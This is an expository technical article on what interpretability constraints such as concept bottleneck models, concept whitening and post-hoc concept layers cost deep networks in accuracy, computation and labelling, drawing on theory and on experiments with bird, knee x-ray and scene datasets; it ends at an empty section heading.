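# What interpretability constraints cost deep models in accuracy, computation and domain knowledge

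## Tying a network's representation to chosen concepts

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which combines a list of numbers using weights set by training and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists between the input and the answer make up the network's hidden representation, and each number in them is the value of one unit, or neuron. In a network that names birds from photographs, the first list holds pixels and the last holds a score for each species. Training adjusts the weights until the right species usually gets the highest score, but it doesn't specify what any number in the hidden representation stands for.

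In concept-based training, a designer first picks properties with human names, such as "hooked bill" or "red wing", then trains the network so that particular parts of its representation stand for them. These preselected properties are called concepts. An opaque model is a network of the same kind trained on the task without this requirement, which makes it the natural baseline for measuring the requirement's drawbacks.

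### What the units of an opaque model stand for

A unit in an opaque model often responds to several things at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition. A feature of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and nothing in training particularly favors lining up that direction with the axis of a single unit. A layer can also represent more features than it has units by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This works if features are rare, because two features that overlap then seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks built for the purpose, but cautioned that it was very unclear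 what would carry over to real networks.

Researchers challenged that picture in late 2026. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and others at Cammarata's company, Goodfire, wrote short descriptions of single neurons (2026). From a description, a second model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that what a neuron added to a model's output combined two unrelated concepts in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model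 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those extracted with a separately trained model.

The debate is still open. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. The number rose with model size in all four families of ordinary, dense models. In Gemma 3, for example, it rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This count indicates how many neurons someone would have to read, but not whether each one is readable, so both findings could hold.

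The dispute matters less for concept-based training than it might seem, because people work out what a legible neuron means only after the network has learned it, while a birder or a radiologist wants the network to use properties they chose beforehand. One of Cammarata's examples detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which nobody would have listed in advance.

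### Four ways to impose concepts on a bird classifier

A common test case is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 112 of its yes/no attributes as concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same 112, explains that "wing color" is split into a separate question for each color, such as red or brown. Because the raw labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged.

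They then took a standard image network, Inception-v3, and gave one of its layers 112 units, one for each attribute. A single linear layer turns those 112 values into scores for 200 species. In this design, called a concept bottleneck model, the photograph affects the answer only through the concept values. Because the last layer is linear, anyone can read off how much "red wing" adds to each species' score.

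A looser design keeps the ordinary path from photograph to species and adds a concept loss, a training term that penalises wrong concept predictions. The last hidden layer must then be useful for predicting bill shape as well as species. This may well improve the representation, but the network does not use the concept predictions to compute the species score, so changing "hooked bill" from "yes" to "no" does not change the predicted species.

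*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces a normalisation layer with a module that removes the correlations between the layer's features and then rotates them, so that pictures of hooked bills score high on one chosen axis and pictures of red wings on another. If the correlations remained, the data could form an elongated cloud in which two unrelated concepts lie in almost the same direction from the centre. The pictures that define the concepts can come from a separate collection, so the bird photographs being classified need no attribute labels. The remaining axes are not tied to any concept, and later layers use all of them.

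In a language model, the concept layer can sit just before the output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* describes a model that splits its internal state into about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" ones that the model learns without labels, and a residual that holds the rest. The concepts feed into the output scores through a linear path, so each prediction breaks down exactly into contributions. If one of the concepts were "birds of prey", a reader could see how much it raised the score of the word "hawk" when the model completed a sentence about a bird with a hooked bill.

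### Every path to the answer, or a few axes

These designs differ most in how much of the network they tie to the concepts, and the loss of accuracy depends on this. In a strict bottleneck, every path to the answer goes through the concepts. If the 112 attributes do not separate two species of gull, more photographs will not help the model tell them apart, provided the concept values carry only what their names mean. They often carry more, a problem known as leakage. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that designers often cannot find a set of concepts that captures everything the task needs, and that a gap in accuracy is then inevitable.

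Whitening constrains the network much less. Decorrelating and rotating a set of features is reversible so long as none of them is redundant, so the next layer could in principle undo it. Any accuracy a whitened network loses must therefore come from how training proceeds, not from information the layer discards. The added concept loss doesn't force the network to discard information either, since the network can still reach the answer by its ordinary path.

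A side channel is any path that bypasses the named concepts, such as the residual in a language model's concept layer. The more a model uses its side channel, the less tightly it is tied to the concepts. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which one extra unit holds the class label, so the last layer can be linear and perfectly legible while ignoring the concepts. A network with a wide side channel that loses no accuracy is therefore considerably weaker evidence that concept constraints preserve accuracy than a strict bottleneck with the same result.

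### The bottleneck objective and three orders of training

Write $g$ for the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into concept values, and $f$ for the part that turns those values into an answer. The prediction is $f(g(x))$. Each training example $i$ comes with the right answer $y^{(i)}$ and the true value $c_j^{(i)}$ of every concept $j$. Training looks for the $f$ and $g$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

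The term $L_Y$ is the task loss, here a penalty for predicting the wrong species. The terms $L_{C_j}$ make up the concept loss, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong concept counts relative to a wrong species. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) gives essentially this objective for concept models with human labels in general.

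Joint training minimises both terms at once, so the task can alter the learned concepts. If a slightly distorted "red wing" helps to tell two species apart, and the penalty is small enough, the distortion stays. Sequential training prevents this by fitting $g$ to the concept labels first, then fitting $f$ to the values that $g$ predicts, errors included. Independent training also fits $g$ to the labels, but fits $f$ to the true concept values, so $f$ receives imperfect predictions only when the model is in use. The joint model becomes opaque as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and approaches the sequentially trained model as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

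Koh and colleagues also worked on 36,369 knee x-rays, grading osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For each task they chose the value of $\lambda$ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The bird setting has more effect than its size suggests because the formula adds one term per concept. With 112 concepts, a weight of 0.01 multiplies the average concept loss by 1.12, whereas with ten concepts it would multiply it by only 0.1. Values of $\lambda$ from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports that its results depend highly on the choice.

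### Interventions

In an intervention, a person sets a concept's value by hand and the model recomputes its answer. If the model predicts a red wing but a birder can see that the wing is black, she overwrites the predicted values, and $f$ computes new species scores without the photograph being processed again.

Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by copying true values from the dataset. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the sequential and joint models for the birds, $f$ receives raw scores rather than yes-or-no values, so the experimenters set a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. They corrected all the colours of a wing together, as a person would, and made no corrections to parts of the bird that the photograph did not show. Accuracy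 rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of attributes, in random order. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

An intervention changes only a number inside the model, not the knee or the bird. Correcting the model's value for swelling could therefore improve the predicted grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Whether a correction helps also depends on how the model was trained. Independent models gained the most, presumably because their $f$ had learned from true concept values. On the knee data, a joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 got slightly worse when the experimenters replaced its concept values with the true ones, because the values it had learned no longer matched the named concepts closely enough.

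### Why people want the constraint

A radiologist who doubts a model's grade can check whether its value for joint-space narrowing agrees with the x-ray, and correct the value if it doesn't. Concepts can also be used to steer a language model. Guide Labs edits their contributions while the model runs, without retraining it.

A less demanding alternative is to train an opaque model and look for the concepts afterwards with a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden representation. When Koh and colleagues tried this on the bird data, linear probes got about 9 percent of attribute values wrong, against 3 percent for the bottleneck models. That gap may partly reflect the network they used. Inception-v3 is a successor to InceptionV1, and Cammarata reports that ordinary architectural improvements took the last layer of InceptionV1 from almost no interpretable neurons to 99 percent or more.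 A probe on a newer network might do better. But interventions require changing one concept in the representation without disturbing others, and even an accurate probe does not show how to do that.

### Three costs

A constraint's effect on accuracy is the difference in task performance between the constrained model and an opaque model with the same architecture, data and training budget. An experiment that holds these fixed is a matched comparison. The belief that concepts reduce accuracy is older than such experiments. Koh and colleagues report that end-to-end neural networks came to outperform concept-based systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals. Those systems were not end-to-end networks, so their older methods may have contributed to the gap as much as the concepts did. The control used by Koh and colleagues is the same network, including its narrow layer, trained without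 the concept loss. They also trained a version without the narrow layer, which separates the effect of narrowing the representation from the effect of tying its units to concepts.

The constraint adds computation during training and every time the model runs, though the amount can be small. The linear layer at the end of the bird bottleneck has 22,400 weights, one for each pair of attribute and species, and Chen and colleagues added their whitening module to already trained networks with one additional pass through the training data. The added computation may be larger for a language model with more than 130,000 concepts, since it can grow with the number of concepts.

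Tying a network to chosen concepts also takes domain knowledge, because somebody must choose the concepts and supply labels or examples of them before training starts. Labelling 112 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million labels. The trained model doesn't need these labels because it predicts the concepts itself, but Sinha and Zhang still describe the human cost of annotation as enormous, and note that some newer methods have language models do the labelling instead. There are also trade-offs between accuracy, computation and labelling. With a longer list of concepts, a strict bottleneck loses less accuracy but needs more labels and computation. A side channel can make up for a short list with little extra labelling or computation, but correcting the concepts may then no longer change the model's answer.

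## What theory says about lost accuracy

An interpretability constraint rules out some of the models that training could otherwise produce. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), which examines trade-offs in machine learning, notes that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. In that case, imposing the constraint lowers accuracy. For a concept bottleneck, a short calculation shows when some accuracy must be lost.

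### The information limit

Let $X$ be the photograph, $\hat C$ the concept values that a strict bottleneck computes from it, $\hat Y$ the answer it computes from those values, and $Y$ the right answer. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source:

$$I(Y;\hat Y)\;\le\; I(Y;\hat C)\;\le\; I(Y;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The right-hand inequality also applies to opaque models, since no network can distinguish two gulls that look identical in the photograph. A bottleneck therefore has to lose accuracy only where the photograph holds information about the species that the concept values lack. If the computed values carry no information about the species beyond what the true concepts $C$ carry, then $I(Y;C)$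 is also an upper limit on how much they carry.

There is a matching limit on accuracy. Someone who sees only the concept values can do no better than name the most common species among birds with those values, which gives a best possible accuracy of

$$A^*(C)=\sum_c \max_y P(C=c,\,Y=y)$$

For example, a model might have to tell apart four equally common bird species using only two yes/no concepts, "hooked bill" and "red wing". Species 1 has both, species 2 has only the hooked bill, and species 3 and 4 have neither. The best rule identifies species 1 and 2 correctly but has to guess between species 3 and 4, which it gets right half the time, so its accuracy is 75 percent. Identifying the species takes 2 bits of information, and the concepts provide only 1.5. Adding a third concept on which species 3 and 4 differ, such as "striped tail", restores 100 percent accuracy, but adding "has feathers"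 doesn't help because all four species have them.

The loss in accuracy depends on how common the confusable species are. If species 3 and 4 each made up 1 percent of the birds, the same two concepts would allow 99 percent accuracy. The bound also assumes that the network outputs the true concept values. With leakage, a network could output a red wing for every bird of species 4 and use the spare combination (0,1) to name all four species correctly.

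Yes/no concept values can carry less information than real numbers can. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a "hard" bottleneck, which passes on only zeros and ones, so the answer depends only on whether each concept is present. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), rounding the concept values this way on the CUB bird images made a plain bottleneck substantially less accurate, but it barely affected hybrid models, which have a second path to the answer. On synthetic images whose concepts held no information about the class, the hybrids still did no worse than an ordinary network. The information limit for hybrids is therefore set by the image rather than by the concepts.

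### Measuring completeness

A list of concepts is complete if their true values suffice to determine the answer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a score. Their main version applies to a network that somebody has already trained, and uses concept scores computed from one of its layers:

$$\eta=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

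The first term in the numerator is the best accuracy that any mapping from the concept scores can reach when the network's remaining layers turn the mapping's output into an answer. The denominator is how far the full network's accuracy exceeds that of random guessing. To rate a list of concepts against the task itself, one can replace the network's predictions with the true labels, which makes $A_{\text{model}}$ equal to 1. The two bird concepts then score (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or two thirds.

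The completeness of a set of concepts cannot be calculated by adding up the value of each concept. Yeh and colleagues consider $m$ concepts, each independently present half the time, and a task whose answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. With all $m$ concepts, completeness is 1. If any one is missing, the rest predict the answer no better than a coin flip, and completeness drops to 0. Few real tasks are this sensitive to a missing concept, but the example shows that having 90 percent of the necessary concepts does not guarantee losing only 10 percent of the accuracy.

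Finding the best mapping is also hard. Yeh and colleagues approximated it by training a small network with 500 hidden units, and a better mapping may have existed. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't require finding the best mapping. It pairs the concepts with a decoder that rebuilds the network's hidden representation from them. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the representation. Then the smallest root-mean-square gap between the network's output and any function of the concepts is at most $L$ times the decoder's reconstruction error.

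This is useful for concepts that an algorithm has extracted from a trained network, since a good reconstruction shows they are nearly complete. It is much less useful for concepts such as "hooked bill" and "red wing", which nobody expects to rebuild the whole representation. A poor reconstruction is inconclusive, because the missing part may not affect the answer. The guarantee also concerns agreement with the network's output, which may be wrong.

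### Losing accuracy with a complete list

Even a complete list of concepts helps only if the network can recognise them. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) bounds the task error of models that represent each concept by mixing two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", according to the predicted probability. The error is at most the error with the true concepts plus a term that grows with the mistakes in the predicted concepts and with the distance between the two vectors. Because this is an upper limit, a mistake about a concept that hardly affects the answer may add much less error.

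The last layer can also be too simple. Debot and Marra give the example of two concepts and an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. The concepts determine the answer, but a linear layer can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, accuracy is therefore at most 75 percent, even with a complete list of concepts and perfect concept predictions. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network would fix this, but nobody could then read off how much each concept contributes.

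### The argument from many good models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For a finite dataset, there are usually many models that are about equally accurate but differ in form and in some of their predictions. These models are called the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model.

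*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$ whose training loss $\hat L(f)$ is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. In the paper's simplest case, the interpretable models are a random sample of all models. If 1 percent of 100,000 models are nearly optimal, a sample of 526 is large enough that, with at least 99 percent probability, its lowest training loss is close to the lowest true loss in the whole class.

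They acknowledge that nobody would pick interpretable models at random. Another of their theorems replaces the assumption of random choice with two others. The loss must change smoothly as the model changes, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it. The set then contains several simple models, and a larger set contains more of them.

A bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts violates the second assumption. In the example, no rule based on the two true concepts can tell species 3 from species 4, which a model must do at least some of the time to exceed 75 percent accuracy. If an opaque network can name all four species, every model in the Rashomon set for a margin of, say, 10 points exceeds that level. The set might contain billions of networks, but none can be a bottleneck that predicts from the two true concepts alone.

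The argument is more convincing for constraints that do not remove information. Later layers can undo a rotation, so each accurate network has infinitely many equally accurate variants, and concept whitening needs only one whose axes line up reasonably well with the concepts. The argument is similarly convincing for a bottleneck with a complete list of concepts and a flexible last layer.

The evidence for large Rashomon sets comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin cites a model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicts rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. Semenova and colleagues studied 52 public datasets using decision trees and polynomial regression. On every dataset, as they allowed more complex models, the training error fell and then levelled off, after which the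 Rashomon ratio shrank. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise in the data favours simpler models. On 19 datasets, it finds larger Rashomon ratios for simpler classes of trees and linear models. None of these experiments constrained a deep network to use named concepts.

Semenova and colleagues also suggest running several standard algorithms as a quick test. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large enough to make searching for an interpretable model worthwhile. The test gives less reason to search on raw images, where deep networks do much better than other methods. Rudin claims that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy in vision, but the supporting example is a network that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, not with concepts listed in advance.

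Rudin also argues, without relying on Rashomon sets, that comparisons on a fixed benchmark miss one way interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and reprocess it, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

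### Less overfitting in a smaller class

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction from a class of models $\mathcal H$ to a subset $\mathcal H_I$ that somebody judges interpretable. They leave open how anyone makes that judgement, so their results cover any such subset, as long as its definition does not depend on the training examples. If $\hat h$ is the model that training produces and $R$ is its true error rate, then

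$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^*(\mathcal H)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^*(\mathcal H)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error $R^*(\mathcal H)$ is the lowest error rate of any model in the class. Restricting the class can raise it or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The estimation error arises because training sees only a finite sample and may pick a model that fits the sample by luck. A smaller class has fewer such models. In the worst case, the gap between training error and true error is of order

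$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it can't be larger for the subset.

As an invented example of how the two errors interact, suppose the best possible opaque bird classifier has 5 percent error and the best possible bottleneck on the two concepts has 25 percent. Trained on a few dozen photographs, the opaque network might overfit and have 40 percent error, compared with 30 percent for the bottleneck. With a million photographs, the opaque network might get down to 6 percent, but the bottleneck can never get below 25 percent because more data doesn't remove the error caused by the constraint.

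However, deep networks often have a VC dimension far above the number of training examples, $m$. The worst-case bound then guarantees nothing, and the outcome depends on the particular data. When the best model in the larger class makes almost no errors, the class's estimation error can also shrink in proportion to $\mathrm{VC}/m$ rather than its square root. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. A constraint that rules out the near-perfect models may therefore increase both approximation and estimation error.

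Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a constraint can make a good model hard to find even when one exists. Their example is a formula with three "and" clauses joined by "or", such as "hooked bill and red wing, or webbed feet and white belly, or long tail". No efficient algorithm can learn formulas in this form unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different, are equal. The task becomes easy if the learner may instead output a long list of three-way "or" clauses joined by "and". With 112 attributes, there are over 11 million such clauses, so the result may be unreadable. The readable formula can be just as accurate and can be identified from fewer examples, but finding it may take too long.

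Some newer results apply this kind of reasoning to bottlenecks. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) shows that an extra constraint on a bottleneck's representation tightens the bound on its test error if the drop in complexity outweighs the rise in training error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a better bound for bottlenecks that limit how much information their concepts carry. Both papers compare one bottleneck with another, so they do not show whether either would match an opaque model. A tighter bound also does not imply a lower error, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* acknowledges.

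Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, obtained a more precise result by studying only three-layer linear networks. Making such a network predict through a concept bottleneck drastically changes its expected error on new data, but having it predict the concepts as additional outputs does not. This fits the earlier distinction between strict bottlenecks and an added concept loss, although networks used in practice are not linear.

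### How many concepts to use

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, give an exact formula for a simple case. A pretrained model such as CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space, turns each image into $d$ numbers. Each concept is a direction in this space, and the right answer is a linear function of the $d$ numbers, without noise. If the images are spread evenly in all directions, the expected squared error of a model with $k$ concepts and $n$ training examples is

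$$R_C=\left(1-\frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R_0+n\left(\frac1d+\frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon$$

$R_0$ is the expected error of a model that uses all $d$ numbers. $\varepsilon$ is the squared length of the part of the correct weights that lies outside the concept directions, so it is zero if the list of concepts is complete. A shorter list reduces the first part of the formula but usually increases $\varepsilon$, which matters more as the number of examples grows. For $d=512$ and 50 concepts, the concept model has the lower expected error at 100 examples if $\varepsilon$ is below about 40 percent of the squared length of all the correct weights, and at 400 examples if it is below about 16 percent.

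The formula describes a predictor that is fitted on all $d$ numbers and then projected onto the concept directions. A bottleneck normally fits its last layer to the concept values instead, and would gain more from a complete list than the formula implies, because without noise $k$ examples would determine the weights exactly. The direction of the effect is the same. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found that short lists did better with few examples and long lists with many.

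Their other theorem concerns misleading features. If most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, a model may learn to rely on the background. The resulting bias in a concept model is proportional to the overlap between the concept directions and the direction for the background. Leaving "indoors" and any closely similar concepts off the list therefore reduces the bias. The information limit applies only to photographs like those in the training data, so discarding information can still raise accuracy on photographs where the correlation no longer holds.

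### How complete real lists are

These results show what follows if a list is complete, or incomplete by a given amount, but not how complete any actual list is. Calculating $A^*(C)$ exactly requires the probability of each species for every combination of concept values. With 112 yes/no attributes, there are about $5\times10^{33}$ combinations, but the CUB collection has only 11,788 photographs. In practice, researchers have to train a classifier on the true concept values and measure its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy is good evidence that the list is nearly complete, but low accuracy could mean either that a concept is missing or that the classifier is poor.

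The answer also depends on how people label the data. Koh and colleagues give all birds of a species the same concept values, chosen by majority vote, so their list is complete as long as no two species share all 112 values. Completeness would be much harder to achieve with separate labels for each bird, because plumage may vary with age or season. Their ten clinical concepts for knee x-rays are labeled separately for each patient, and two patients with identical values might well have different grades of arthritis.

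Debot and Marra's claim that a gap in accuracy is inevitable is therefore an empirical judgement about the lists of concepts that people can write. It may be right for many tasks, but it isn't a theorem. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar likewise expect that for some tasks no list of human concepts will be good enough, for instance because the answer depends on features that experts don't know about.

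## Image classifiers trained with and without concept constraints

Because theory cannot say how complete a real list of concepts is, researchers have to measure the loss of accuracy in matched comparisons.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues made such comparisons in 2020 on the bird photographs and knee x-rays, using all three training orders. The opaque bird model named the wrong species for 17.5 percent of test photographs, compared with 19.9 percent for the jointly trained bottleneck, 24.0 percent for the independent one and 24.3 percent for the sequential one. Their description of the models as comparable is reasonable for the joint model but generous for the other two, which made nearly 40 percent more mistakes than the opaque one.

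Wrong concept predictions are a more likely explanation for the sequential model's lower accuracy than the narrow layer or an incomplete concept list. The model got 3.4 percent of attribute values wrong, or nearly four of the 112 for an average bird, and a single linear layer then had to pick one of 200 species from this flawed description. An incomplete list is an unlikely cause because all birds of a species have the same 112 values. The narrow layer isn't the cause, since an opaque network without it got 17.3 percent of images wrong.

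The joint model predicted attributes only slightly better, with an error of 3.1 percent, so its advantage must come largely from something else. Joint training also adjusts the raw scores behind the yes/no predictions to suit the task, so some of the extra accuracy may come from leakage. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead of raw scores to the last layer, the joint model's error rose to 22.4 percent but interventions worked better. This is only weak evidence of leakage, because they suspect that probabilities make training harder, and probabilities are also easier to set by hand during an intervention.

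In the knee-grading task, the constraint improved accuracy for the sequential and joint models, which had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 in the grade, compared with 0.441 for the opaque model. The independent model's error was 0.435, but it varied too much between runs to count as a difference from the opaque model. This task is unusually favorable to a bottleneck because radiologists use the ten concepts directly when they assign the grade.

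Koh and colleagues also analysed a linear version of the problem, in which $k$ concepts depend on $d$ input numbers and the answer depends only on the concepts. With many training examples, the error above the unavoidable minimum satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of opaque model}}\;\le\;\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by that of the noise in the answer. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the bottleneck's excess error is at most about 18 percent of the opaque model's. The bottleneck has the advantage when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the answer.

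The bottlenecks are trained on concept labels and the opaque model is trained without them, so these comparisons are not perfectly matched. A network trained on the same labels, with an added concept loss but no bottleneck, had the lowest error on the birds, at 16.2 percent. The joint bottleneck's error is 3.7 points higher than that network's, compared with 2.4 points higher than the opaque model's. On the knees, the network with the added loss had an error of 0.425, within the variation between runs of the best bottlenecks. Much of the bottleneck's advantage on the knees may therefore come from the additional labels.

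The concept labels were especially useful when data was scarce. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as an opaque model trained on all of them. However, the bottleneck needs ten concept labels and a grade for each x-ray, while the opaque model needs only the grade, so the smaller set still requires almost three times as many labels. Using fewer x-rays with more labels makes sense if additional x-rays are expensive and a radiologist is already looking at each one. On the birds, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the opaque one when trained on few photographs, but the other two bottlenecks were less accurate than the opaque model at every training set size.

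In another experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, such as a forest path or a coffee shop. Each species had its own kind of background during training, and the experimenters shuffled the pairings for the test. The opaque model, which was the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, got 62.7 percent wrong, compared with 48.2 to 49.6 percent for the three bottlenecks. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The test exaggerates a problem that would usually be milder in real data, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every list of concepts to help.

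These figures exclude the benefit of interventions, which on the knee task was much larger than any difference between the models without interventions. When Koh and colleagues used a linear layer instead of a small network to compute the grade, accuracy before interventions stayed about the same, but interventions helped less. The researchers could not explain why.

### One whitened layer

Chen and colleagues tested concept whitening on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They whitened one layer in each of four trained networks, then continued training for one pass through the data. In each run they tied three axes to concepts drawn at random from 80 kinds of object, such as "person" or "airplane". The table gives averages over five runs and different choices of layer. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of photographs where the network's top prediction is correct,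 and top-5 accuracy is the percentage where the correct answer is among its top five.

| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, whitened | Change in top-1 | Change in top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

The differences in accuracy are small, but the constraint is also small, since tying three of the 512 axes in ResNet18's 16th layer to concepts leaves 509 for anything else the task needs. Going from three concepts to nine reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy with many more concepts than that.

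The choice of layer mattered somewhat more. ResNet18 scored about 54.0 percent with an early layer whitened and 53.5 percent with the 16th, one percentage point below the original. The loss was largest at the 16th layer, which is also where concepts are generally purest, meaning that pictures of a concept stand out most clearly on its axis.

Chen and colleagues do not report giving the original networks the same extra pass through the data. ResNet50 gained up to 0.6 points when they whitened an early layer, and some of that gain may come from the extra training. If so, whitening itself reduces accuracy slightly more than the table shows. Because all four networks had already learned the task, the experiment also doesn't show whether a network whitened from the start would do as well.

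### Concept layers on frozen networks

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, also started from trained networks, but froze them and computed the answer only from concepts. Let $z$ be the list of features that the frozen network computes just before its answer. For each concept, they took 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, found the flat boundary that best separates the two groups' features, and took the direction perpendicular to it as the concept's direction. The concept's value is the length of $z$ along this direction. A linear layer then computes the answer from the concept values, with a penalty in training that pushes most of its weights towards zero. The example images can come from another dataset, so the training images need no concept labels.

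Constraining the classifier to 170 general visual concepts, such as "dog", "snow" and "stripes", lowered accuracy from 88.8 to 77.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 70.1 to 52.0 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On the bird images, with the 112 attributes as concepts, accuracy fell only from 61.2 to 58.8 percent.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried eight dermatological concepts on photographs of skin lesions. The chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one collection, and from 0.821 to 0.736 when they transferred the model to a second. They describe both results as matching the original model, which is hard to defend for the second.

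To recover lost accuracy, they added a residual: another linear layer that leads from $z$ directly to the answer. This brought CIFAR-100 back up to 68.0 percent. But if the rows of $C$ are the concept directions, $W$ holds the weights on the concepts and $R$ holds the weights of the residual, the scores for the classes are, apart from constants,

$$WCz+Rz=(WC+R)\,z$$

Since $R$ can be any matrix, so can $WC+R$. The model with the residual can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on $z$, including the opaque one, even if the concepts are useless, so its accuracy is almost no evidence that the concepts are sufficient. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reply that they fit the residual only after fixing the concept weights, and that it mostly changes predictions that were wrong. The concepts therefore contribute more to the predictions than the algebra guarantees, but that doesn't make them complete.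 *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the residual as preserving performance but making the model less faithful to the bottleneck.

### From small datasets to ImageNet

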